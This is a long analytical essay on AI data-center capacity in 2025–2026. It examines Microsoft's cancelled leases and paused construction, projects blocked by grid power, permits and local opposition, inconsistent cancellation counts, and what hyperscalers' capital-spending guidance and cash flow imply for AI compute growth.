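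Later that month, Wells Fargo's analysts heard from industry contacts that Amazon had paused some leasing talks, mostly outside the United States. It had not cancelled any signed leases. The analysts thought Amazon was "digesting aggressive recent lease-up deals", according to Cyprus Mail's *Amazon has halted some data center leasing talks, analysts say* (2025), and weren't sure the pause was worrying. Miller called it routine and said Amazon had made no fundamental change to its expansion plans.

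### How much capacity Microsoft gave up

The best-known figure, 200 megawatts, was also the smallest. Patel and colleagues estimated that Microsoft still held binding leases on about 5 gigawatts of data centers due to open between 2025 and 2028, or 25 times as much. They argued that the 2 gigawatts reported in March were all non-binding letters of intent, and that such letters actually totaled much more. They didn't expect the halt in leasing to affect Microsoft's capacity before 2027.

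They were more concerned about 1.5 gigawatts of Microsoft's own projects, which it had planned to open in 2025 and 2026. Photographs showed some groundwork but little progress on the buildings, and Microsoft had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. In November, a follow-up, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), put the total at over 3.5 gigawatts of paused capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028.

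Microsoft doesn't publish its total capacity, which makes it hard to put these figures in proportion. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* compares the 200 megawatts with some 20 gigawatts of leased power, but gives no source for that estimate. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that it had added a gigawatt in three months and was on track to double its capacity in about two years. At a gigawatt per quarter, it would add 8 gigawatts in two years, which gives a rough estimate of 8 gigawatts for its starting capacity. On that estimate, the cancelled leases were equal to about 2.5% of its capacity, and the 1.5 gigawatts of frozen projects to almost 20%.

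SemiAnalysis estimates that one of Microsoft's newest AI buildings draws about 300 megawatts and holds over 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that density, the 200 megawatts of cancelled leases would hold about 100,000 chips, and the 1.5 gigawatts of frozen projects about 750,000. Each GB200 does roughly as many operations per second as 2.5 H100s, so the cancelled leases could have held the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The frozen projects could have held about 1.9 million, or 9%. These are upper limits, since Microsoft would have used some of the space for ordinary cloud computing.

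The slowdown in Microsoft's own construction was therefore a bigger event than the lease cancellations, although it got much less attention. It was also harder for other companies to make up for. A landlord who loses a tenant can offer the building to Google, but another company can use a half-built campus on Microsoft's land only if Microsoft sells or rents it to them. Rivals could still buy the chips and cooling equipment that Microsoft didn't order, which would have offset part of the loss.

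### Oversupply, OpenAI or ordinary pacing

The technology writer Ed Zitron gave the most pessimistic interpretation. In *Power Cut*, he asked why Microsoft would cancel a gigawatt of capacity while saying it didn't have enough. One possible answer was that it was short of capacity now but expected to have plenty soon. Zitron argued that Microsoft would have had no reason to cancel so much if it had seen a massive opportunity. He concluded that it no longer wanted to build for OpenAI and had begun to doubt the future of generative AI as a whole.

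This argument was stronger than Microsoft's public replies suggested. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* reports that SemiAnalysis also found weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products. In an interview just before the February note, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that "there will be an overbuild" of AI infrastructure and said he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. He may have hoped to rent cheaply from companies that had built too much.

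Zitron was right that Microsoft had expected its capacity shortage to end, but demand grew faster than the company had planned for. In October 2025, Hood told investors, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." Microsoft now expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. Hood said the shortage over the past few years had not really been of chips but of the space and power to run them, which Microsoft had stopped adding.

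Microsoft's behavior supports Hood's account. By November 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, it was looking for almost any capacity it could get quickly. It had even begun renting chips from neoclouds and reselling them to its customers. This earns much less than using its own data centers, so Microsoft would have no reason to do it if it had empty buildings.

TD Cowen's phrase "oversupply relative to its current demand forecast" is therefore a fairly accurate description of what Microsoft believed in early 2025. But that forecast was badly wrong about how much AI capacity customers would want a few months later. When a buyer's rivals are looking at the same technology and leasing more, the buyer's doubts are weaker evidence about future demand than they first appear.

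OpenAI's move to other suppliers explains why Microsoft in particular would have needed less data-center capacity. Microsoft had reserved capacity assuming it would get OpenAI's future work. Much of that capacity was in places where ordinary cloud customers would have difficulty using it, so Microsoft couldn't easily fill it without OpenAI. By late 2025, OpenAI had signed large compute contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. The Oracle contracts alone were worth more than $420 billion.

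It's less clear whether OpenAI left Microsoft or Microsoft turned it away. OpenAI's leaders had complained that Microsoft was building too slowly, and the delay at the Wisconsin site supports that complaint. The site's first phase was still not running more than two years after construction began, while Oracle broke ground in Abilene in May 2024 and started operating there in September 2025. But Microsoft also turned down some of the work. SemiAnalysis calculated that OpenAI would have provided close to half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years. It also put the return on Oracle's AI investment at about 20%, compared with 35% to 40% for Microsoft as a whole. A cautious company could refuse the work because of that dependence on one customer and the lower return, even if it had no doubts about AI.

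The break was also only partial. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft announced that month that the Wisconsin site would open in 2026 and eventually grow to 2 gigawatts, which made the pause look more like a delay. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Microsoft was picking up a Texas data-center project that OpenAI hadn't wanted.

In IT Brew's *Microsoft disinvestment in AI data centers has some in tech industry wondering*, Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called Microsoft's behavior "business as usual" for a company that spent $80 billion a year, and pointed out that many of the leases had never been signed. That explains the 200 megawatts well, but not Microsoft's other cutbacks. Microsoft stopped signing new leases after mid-2024 and still hadn't resumed in late April 2025, a pause of at least ten months and perhaps more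 than a year. Its share of the hyperscalers' leased but unopened capacity fell from over 60% to under 25%. The construction freeze doesn't look routine either, particularly as Microsoft had been building much faster a year earlier.

Some leases were probably cancelled because the buildings were late, a reason TD Cowen's contacts gave. Late buildings can't explain the slowdown in Microsoft's own construction, because SemiAnalysis found that many of the stalled campuses already had power and all the necessary permits.

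The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Microsoft had reserved far more capacity than it was sure to need, then lost or declined much of the OpenAI work that capacity was meant for, and didn't expect other customers to replace that demand so quickly. Some landlords' delays gave it a convenient way out of leases. Pausing construction made its 2026 capacity shortage worse.

### A true report about one company

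TD Cowen's reports were largely accurate about Microsoft, but it was a mistake to treat Microsoft as representative of the industry. It had been the largest tenant by a wide margin for 18 months, so its exit left a noticeable gap in demand and gave the landlords it left good reason to sound worried. Its exit also made many sites available to companies that had been struggling to get them. TipRanks' *AWS pausing some colocation leasing talks, says Wells Fargo* reports that Wells Fargo's analysts, in their notes on Amazon's pause, pointed out that Meta, Google and Oracle were all still leasing.

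The dropped leases probably made little difference to total compute. The frozen construction did leave Microsoft with less capacity in 2025 and 2026, and other companies could replace only part of it by building more. The effect on AI timelines was probably even smaller, because OpenAI, the frontier lab whose needs lay behind most of the cancelled plans, got its compute from companies that built faster. The change may even have brought some of that compute online sooner. Microsoft and the customers who had to wait for Azure lost the most.

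Much of this was already visible by the end of March 2025, less than five weeks after the first note, when TD Cowen named Google and Meta as the new tenants. Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon also took over some of the sites that Microsoft had dropped, although Amazon's own pause in April had seemed to confirm that the whole industry was pulling back.

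## Projects stopped by power, permits, voters and ageing chips

In early 2025, Microsoft gave up data centers partly because it expected to need less capacity. Many projects that ran into trouble in 2026 had willing customers but lacked electricity, a permit or local consent. Others had no customer, or had chips that their customer no longer wanted.

### No grid power until the 2030s

A data center needs a grid connection, and the grid operator decides how much power the center gets and when. In September 2025 the British neocloud Nscale announced a site at Loughton, in Essex, where Microsoft would rent 23,040 Nvidia chips. Nscale planned to install them by the first quarter of 2027. The site would have used 50 megawatts at first, with room to expand to 90.

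Construction was already late when grid officials told Nscale that they couldn't supply enough power until the 2030s. By that time, the planned chips would have been several generations old. Microsoft then ended the agreement in October 2026, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026).

This looks like a supply constraint. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Nscale, for sites in Texas, Portugal and Norway, and told investors the same month that it had more demand than it could serve. Keeping those contracts is not conclusive evidence, because Microsoft may have had no right to leave them. It was also reviewing its deals with other suppliers at the time, so it may have welcomed the chance to leave this one.

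The loss is small. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, Loughton would have held the equivalent of about 58,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the computing power chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Nscale can install the chips elsewhere, and it is still looking for another source of power for Loughton.

### A notice that delays the rent

A developer can avoid the wait for the grid by building its own power plant, but the plant usually needs an air-quality permit. Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, has had trouble getting one. Oracle is the tenant, and the campus is also tied to OpenAI. D'Ammassa (2026) reports in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* that the campus is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque.

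In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl that was developing a US data center. Rao (2026) reported in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that officials delayed the permits.

A force majeure clause excuses a company from some of its duties, or postpones them, when something outside its control interferes with them. To use the clause, the company sends the other side a notice explaining the problem. The notice doesn't end the contract, and the other side can dispute it.

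Oracle's notice delays an increase in its rent. It pays less while the campus is under development and more afterwards, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl will still collect the higher rent for as many years as planned. It has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development, rising to around 11% on completion. A year's delay would therefore cut its income for that year from about $330 million to $270 million.

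Many investors seem to have feared something worse, since companies often use force majeure to escape a contract. Oracle's shares fell about 4%. But Reuters' source said Oracle couldn't end the lease under any circumstances and was responsible for the costs of the project's debt.

A tenant that asks to pay later instead of leaving still expects to get the compute, but doesn't want to pay full rent for a building without power. The request may also mean that the tenant is short of cash.

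Activity at the site suggests that Oracle still wanted the campus. The company said Jupiter was on schedule to open in 2028. In mid-October crews were working near the cooling equipment, although work on the power plant couldn't begin without the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

The project's proposed connection to the local utility, El Paso Electric, led to another dispute. County commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a notice that the connection might breach the terms of the project's industrial revenue bonds, a financing arrangement with the county, as Willis (2026) reported in *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*. At the end of October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the permit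 timetable unrealistic. Jupiter is another example of a supply constraint, which so far has led to a possible delay but no cancellation.

### Chips that one customer no longer wants

Microsoft had rented AI chips from Oracle since 2023. In 2026 it declined to renew the contract and spent several months turning off the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the chips, an older Nvidia generation, no longer met Microsoft's specifications.

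A customer may drop old chips even if it needs more compute overall. Older chips have less memory and slower connections, which makes them a poor choice for the largest new models, and they use more electricity for the same work.

Oracle replied that demand for older chips was also strong. It had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. This figure covers only customers who renewed, so departures such as Microsoft's don't lower it. The rise in H100 rental prices during 2026 is better evidence for Oracle's claim.

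The lapsed rental is therefore best counted as a reallocation. Microsoft gets its compute from newer hardware, and Oracle can rent the old chips to another customer. Total compute falls only if the old chips sit idle, and it would rise if Oracle replaced them with newer ones that did more work with the same power.

### A site without a customer

Crusoe, which builds data centers and rents out AI chips, paused a planned Wyoming data center after failing to win customers, including Google, according to *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026). This is the closest case here to a pullback in demand.

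However, one site without a tenant is weak evidence about overall demand. Google may have disliked the location, the price or the opening date. If buyers were losing interest, finished buildings would also be standing empty, but vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Crusoe's pause would be stronger evidence of falling demand if developers with power and permits in several other places couldn't find tenants either.

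### How voters and local governments stop a project

Most large data centers need a local government to rezone land or grant a permit, which gives opponents several chances to stop them. Residents object to the demand for water and electricity, the loss of farmland, and secrecy about who will use the site. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) covers 46 projects that local opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. In 20 of these, the developer withdrew before a formal vote.

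Local approval doesn't guarantee that a data center will be built. The board of Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a data center, then removed data centers from its zoning code six months later. In Warrenton, Virginia, all four council members who had approved an Amazon project lost their seats in 2024. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

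Some projects go ahead despite strong opposition. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

In November 2026, voters in dozens of cities across the country approved restrictions or bans on data centers, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). These measures apply only in the cities that passed them.

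State moratoria cover a much larger area than local ones. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year. Within weeks, Texas halted approvals of new grid connections for data centers until regulators have audited the centers' power, water, taxes and ownership, according to Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked*.

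Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states, and in November some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium. Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments now act before anyone has proposed a project.

### What the cancellation counts include

The most quoted figure for the third quarter of 2026, $64 billion, comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, which counted 16 American projects that community opposition had stopped. There were seven in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

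For the same three months, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about $130 billion. Other trackers use different definitions again:

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | Q3 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped by community opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | Q3 2026 | – | About $130 billion | Cancelled after sustained local opposition |
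| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion | The same |
| RegLayer | 2026, reported in October | 47 | – | Large projects that fell through for any reason |
| Data Center Watch | Q1 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | Q2 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | The same |

The Financial Times published the count of 47 large projects, which comes from the data firm RegLayer. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, attributes the losses to high interest rates and weak bond markets as well as local opposition. RegLayer's count can't be added to Relae's or Heatmap's, because many of the same projects probably appear in all three. Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), include delays, so the fall from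 75 projects to 45 may not mean that fewer were cancelled.

Gutierrez said in July that Relae counts only projects of at least 100 megawatts or ones whose developers said they were for AI. It leaves out projects that failed because they couldn't get a grid connection, so Loughton wouldn't have qualified even if it had been in the United States. The earlier count of 46 included 14 stalled projects that might still go ahead. The third-quarter count is stricter because all 16 of its projects had ended in a rejection, a ban or a withdrawal.

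The dollar values are less reliable than the project counts. Gutierrez put the value of the 46 projects at $137 billion to $172 billion, but the summary gives only the top of the range, "more than US$170 billion". Eleven projects had no usable figure. One Amazon project is listed at $39 million because only the land price was public, and another developer's $8.85 billion project included a huge gas power plant.

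### Why announcements overstate the loss

Developers announce far more than they will build. As with leases, a company may pursue several sites for each one it needs, and a developer may propose a campus before it has a tenant, financing or power. Proposals are most likely to fail early, according to Heatmap. Christian reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein think only about 35% of planned facilities are feasible. At that rate, developers would have built about $22 billion of the data centers in Relae's $64 billion total.

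Even that $22 billion would have been spent over several years. It is therefore misleading to compare the year's $260 billion of cancellations with the $800 billion or more that Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to invest in 2026, as if a third of that investment had disappeared.

A withdrawal may also be temporary. In 2025, Google withdrew a project in Indianapolis minutes before a decisive council vote. Withdrawing let it reapply after three months, instead of the year it would have had to wait after a rejection.

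Other errors make the counts too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap considers its total an undercount. The total also leaves out some projects stuck behind state moratoria. No tracker can count the projects that developers never proposed because they expected them to be blocked. As more places adopt bans in advance, the number of cancellations could fall while lost capacity rises.

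### Whether the projects move elsewhere

The effect on compute depends on what the buyer does next. If a county rejects a data center and the company builds the same one in a neighboring state, the main effect is a delay.

There is good evidence that much of the construction moves elsewhere. Vincent reports record construction in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia, long the largest market. Virginia had also lost more projects to local opposition than any other state, 11 of the 46 in Gutierrez's count. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising despite cancellations and moratoria. Companies can also redirect chips easily, because they can order them without deciding exactly where each one will go.

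But buildings that began construction in 2026 mostly got their land, permits and power earlier, so rising construction starts can't show that projects stopped in late 2026 will be built elsewhere. Low vacancy means few empty buildings to move into, so a displaced developer has to start again and may wait years for a new grid connection. If power limits the whole industry, a project that moves may take electricity that another data center would have used.

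The restrictions are also spreading to places that would otherwise take displaced projects. The most important is Texas, which has long attracted developers with cheap land and quick approvals. A developer rejected by one county can usually build elsewhere, but a long pause in Texas together with bans in many other states would leave far fewer alternatives. Most projects stopped so far have probably been replaceable. Fewer of those stopped in 2027 will be if the Texas audit takes a long time or other large states follow.

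### How much compute could be lost, and when

The cases differ in how much capacity is at stake and how soon anyone would miss it.

| Case | Cause | Capacity at stake | Earliest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | Supply constraint (grid power) | 50 megawatts | Early 2027 |
| Project Jupiter | Supply constraint (permits and power) | 2.45 gigawatts, probably late rather than lost | 2028 |
| Microsoft's Oracle rental | Reallocation | None, unless the chips stand idle | – |
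| Crusoe in Wyoming | No customer, possibly a demand pullback | A site without a tenant | Unclear |
| Local opposition, Q3 2026 | Supply constraint (permission to build) | 16 projects | Late 2027, but mostly 2028 or later |

A rough estimate of the permanent loss is

lost capacity = announced capacity × chance of being built × share not replaced

Only 15 of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's study disclosed their capacity, which came to about 8.2 gigawatts. If the others were the same size on average, the total would be about 25 gigawatts. That estimate is probably too high, because developers are more likely to publicize the size of very large projects. If 35% of the 25 gigawatts would otherwise have been built, using Bernstein's figure, and half of that was replaced elsewhere, the loss is about 4.4 gigawatts.

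If communities also stop 16 projects every quarter for two more years, that would be another 128 projects, or about 70 gigawatts of planned capacity. Under the same assumptions, this would count as a further loss of 12 gigawatts, bringing the total to almost 17.

Data centers are on pace to need 167 gigawatts by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). If AI accounts for half of that, the smaller loss is 5% of AI capacity and the larger one is 20%. While compute grows 2.5-fold a year, making up a 5% loss takes about three weeks and a 20% loss about three months. If growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by then, the 20% loss would take more than six months to make up. These results depend heavily on the share that developers replace, which is a guess. With no replacement, both losses would double.

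Delays could matter more than cancellations, and they take effect sooner. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database, but more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had been late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. By July, Patrizio (2026) was reporting in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the year's capacity could be late. SemiAnalysis has disputed claims of this kind.

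If every new data center opened six months late, the world would have about 37% less compute at any given time than if they all opened on schedule. If a quarter of them were six months late, the shortfall would be about 9%. Many projects were already late in 2025, yet compute still roughly tripled that year. Forecasts based on recent growth therefore already include the usual delays, and only longer or more frequent delays are a reason to lower them.

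## What capital-spending guidance measures and how to read a change

Counts of cancelled projects can't show whether a company is building less overall. Spending guidance is better for this because it covers all of a company's sites. But guidance is in dollars, and that amount can change when the planned computing power doesn't. In 2026, Microsoft lowered its guidance twice while it was short of capacity, and Amazon raised its guidance by $20 billion because memory had become more expensive.

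### What the number includes

A company bases its guidance on what it expects to receive and pay for in the period, such as half-finished buildings, chips on order and leases about to begin. It agreed to many of these projects, orders and leases months or years earlier, so much of the uncertainty is about their timing and cost.

Forecasts are therefore often off by several billion dollars, in either direction. Microsoft predicted capital spending of $30 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later it forecast more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Both times, Microsoft said it had too little capacity.

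The four hyperscalers also count different things as capital spending, especially when they lease. None of them counts operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent, but they differ on finance leases, which resemble buying on credit. Suppose a company takes a $10 billion data center on a 15-year finance lease. Microsoft adds the full $10 billion to its capital spending when the lease begins. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), Meta adds only the principal it repays. That would average about $670 million a year. Amazon gives its guidance in cash terms, so the start of the lease would add nothing.

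Microsoft's financial year can also cause confusion because it runs from July to June. The company spent about $145 billion in the year to June 2026 and expects to spend $170 billion in calendar 2026. Anyone who confuses the two periods would mistake the $25 billion difference for a change in spending plans.

Guidance also leaves out most of what a company has promised to pay later. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that had not started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these are more than five times its capital-spending guidance for 2026. Some of the money will never count as capital spending, because the commitments also cover electricity and video rights. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.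 These can help a developer borrow and build without adding to Alphabet's capital spending.

Capital-spending guidance can also leave out construction done through joint ventures. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Its partners will pay about $33 billion of that, and Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Meta's 2026 guidance therefore understates how much is being built for it.

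Amazon's guidance, by contrast, overstates spending on AI because it includes robots and satellites. By Fitzgerald's count, the cloud division's share of Amazon's capital spending fell from 88% in the second quarter of 2026 to 73% in the third. Amazon's total capital spending rose by $24 billion between those quarters, and more than half of that came from outside the cloud division.

### Guidance from early 2025 to October 2026

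The table below gives the companies' guidance and spending in billions of dollars. Most of the 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald's quarterly counts.

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, for 2025 | about 100 | 75 | 60–65 | 80 (year to June 2025) | – |
| October 2025, for 2025 | about 125 | 91–93 | 70–72 | – | – |
| Spent in 2025 | 128 | 91 | 72 | about 118 | about 410 |
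| Early 2026, for 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | over 640 |
| April 2026, for 2026 | 200 | 180–190 | 125–145 | 190 | 695–725 |
| July 2026, for 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October 2026, for 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |
| Spent January–September 2026 | 179 | 132 | 86 | 118 | 515 |

Companies tend to set their guidance low and raise it during the year. Alphabet spent 22% more in 2025 than it had first planned, and Amazon about 28% more. Alphabet had already raised its figure to $85 billion before it gave the October range, according to Moomoo (2025), a trading platform. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised the midpoint of their guidance by 10% to 12% between the start of the year and October. A small increase during the year is therefore normal, and is weak evidence that AI spending is speeding up.

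The October guidance minus spending through September leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion, both far more than in any earlier quarter. Amazon would have $41 billion left, about half of what it spent in the third quarter.

The apparent sharp cut at Amazon rests on an unreliable comparison. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases. The third quarter included unusually heavy spending outside the cloud division, which may not recur. Amazon may also spend more than the roughly $220 billion in its guidance. If its total falls in the fourth quarter, the cloud division's share will show whether AI was a major factor.

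### Microsoft's two cuts

Microsoft's guidance for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. On these numbers alone, the company appears to have cut its plans by more than a tenth in six months.

The July reduction came from a new assumption about how long buildings last. Microsoft had assumed a useful life of 15 years for its data centers and offices, and it raised that to 25 years from the start of July. Under one test in American accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the property's remaining useful life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so under this test it would change from a finance lease to an operating lease and no longer count as capital spending.

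Hood told investors that Microsoft's expectations for the year were otherwise unchanged. Fitzgerald concluded that $15 billion had moved from capital spending to operating costs, and *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (UBS, 2026) also treated the change as an accounting matter. Microsoft would still get the buildings and the chips planned for them, so the July reduction had no effect on compute.

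The October cut meant less spending in 2026, but the figures suggest a delay. Microsoft had spent $72.9 billion in the first half of the year, and its July guidance allowed about $50 billion for the third quarter and $52 billion for the fourth. It then spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, about $5 billion less than expected, and lowered its full-year guidance by the same amount. This left its fourth-quarter plan unchanged at about $52 billion. A demand pullback would normally lower the plans for later periods too, as Meta's did in 2022–23.

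Hood blamed outside suppliers, who would deliver some capacity only in the second half, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). This presumably meant January to June 2027, the second half of Microsoft's financial year. Microsoft's sales figures support Hood's explanation. Azure's revenue grew 48%, up from 43% in the previous quarter, and Microsoft forecast growth of up to 50% for the next one. Its engineers were also getting more work out of existing processors and storage to serve more customers, which would have been less urgent with spare machines.

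The late deliveries leave Microsoft with less compute for a few months. Even if it had lost this capacity for good, the $5 billion would be only 0.7% of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026, far too little to change a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

A drop in Microsoft's spending had already caused a smaller false alarm in April. The company's capital spending fell to $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which Microsoft (2026) attributed to normal variation in construction and the timing of leases. Azure grew 40% that quarter, and customers still wanted more than Microsoft could provide.

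### When higher spending buys little extra compute

Amazon and Alphabet both raised their guidance in July 2026, Amazon by $20 billion and Alphabet by $15 billion. Amazon explained that memory had become more expensive. If higher prices accounted for the whole increase, Amazon would pay 10% more for the same equipment it had already planned to buy.

Alphabet mainly cited faster delivery of capacity, so it would have more compute in 2026 than it had planned, although some of that compute may otherwise have arrived in 2027. The two increases add up to $35 billion of new spending, but possibly less than half of that would buy additional compute in 2026.

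Higher prices also explain part of the growth in Microsoft's capital spending. Its April guidance of $190 billion included about $25 billion for more expensive components, according to *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026). That guidance is 61% above the roughly $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025, or 40% above it without the $25 billion. A model of AI progress that used the 61% figure would overstate the growth in what Microsoft was buying by about half.

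Microsoft's change in how it counts leases is large enough to affect how the four companies' combined guidance should be read. Under Microsoft's April method, the October guidance would total $735–755 billion, with a midpoint about $35 billion above April's. Amazon's higher memory costs account for $20 billion of that increase.

When a company raises its spending guidance to cover higher prices, the increase still provides some evidence about demand. Amazon could have kept its guidance at $200 billion and bought less equipment. By choosing to pay more, it showed that it still expected the equipment to be worth the cost. Melissa Otto of S&P Global made a similar point in April, telling Gerut that the higher spending plans showed companies were willing to pay more for components. Amazon's increase is reasonable evidence against a demand pullback, even though it is poor evidence that compute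 will grow faster.

Conversely, if the memory shortage ended and prices fell, companies could lower their guidance and still buy everything they had planned. A fall in guidance in 2027 for that reason might be mistaken for the end of the boom.

### Spending more cash than comes in

Even spending that buys no extra compute uses cash, and the hyperscalers have less to spare than they did a year ago. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. It was $150.6 billion over the 12 months to June. If the 12-month total fell by the same dollar amount again in the fourth quarter, it would be negative by the end of the year.

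Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for two quarters in a row, at minus $5.9 billion and then minus $9.1 billion. Its third-quarter capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of its cash from operations, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The shortfall also reflected a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, in a year when Alphabet had begun selling complete systems of its own AI chips. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been close to zero, compared with about $24 billion a year earlier.

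Amazon's much larger deficit, $42.4 billion over 12 months, came from higher capital spending rather than a weakening business. Its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon attributed the increase in purchases primarily to AI.

Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed the strain on its cash to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as AI spending. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose 68% while its revenue rose 26%, and that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%.

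Microsoft is in a stronger position. It had free cash flow of $19.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and expects free cash flow to stay positive over the financial year to June 2027. Part of this advantage comes from leasing buildings, which spreads their cost over many years.

Investors reacted very differently to the late-October results. Alphabet's shares fell 13% even though it hadn't changed its spending guidance. The fall wiped out about $500 billion of market value and was the worst trading day in the company's history, according to Chittum. Its search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it also missed forecasts. Investors were worried about how quickly it was using up cash, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading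 on the day it lowered its guidance.

These movements are poor evidence about demand for AI, because Alphabet and Amazon both reported very fast growth in their cloud businesses. They are better evidence about how much the companies can spend. Search and retail help pay for the data centers, so weakness there can limit AI spending even if AI is selling well.

### How the companies fund the gap

A hyperscaler that spends more than its operations bring in can use its savings, borrow, sell shares, find partners or stop buying back its own shares. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, and bought back no shares. The $41.1 billion total was more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter, but it will probably need much of that soon. If its operations bring in about $42 billion again in the fourth quarter, its planned spending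 will exceed that by $21–31 billion.

Gerut also reported that Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July and offered extra yield to attract buyers, which suggests that even a very large and profitable company had to pay lenders a little more to borrow so much at once. Meta uses joint ventures, so its partners pay for most of the construction and Meta pays rent later. Microsoft still funds itself mainly from its operations, and it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the second quarter through dividends and buybacks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that rely more on capital markets.

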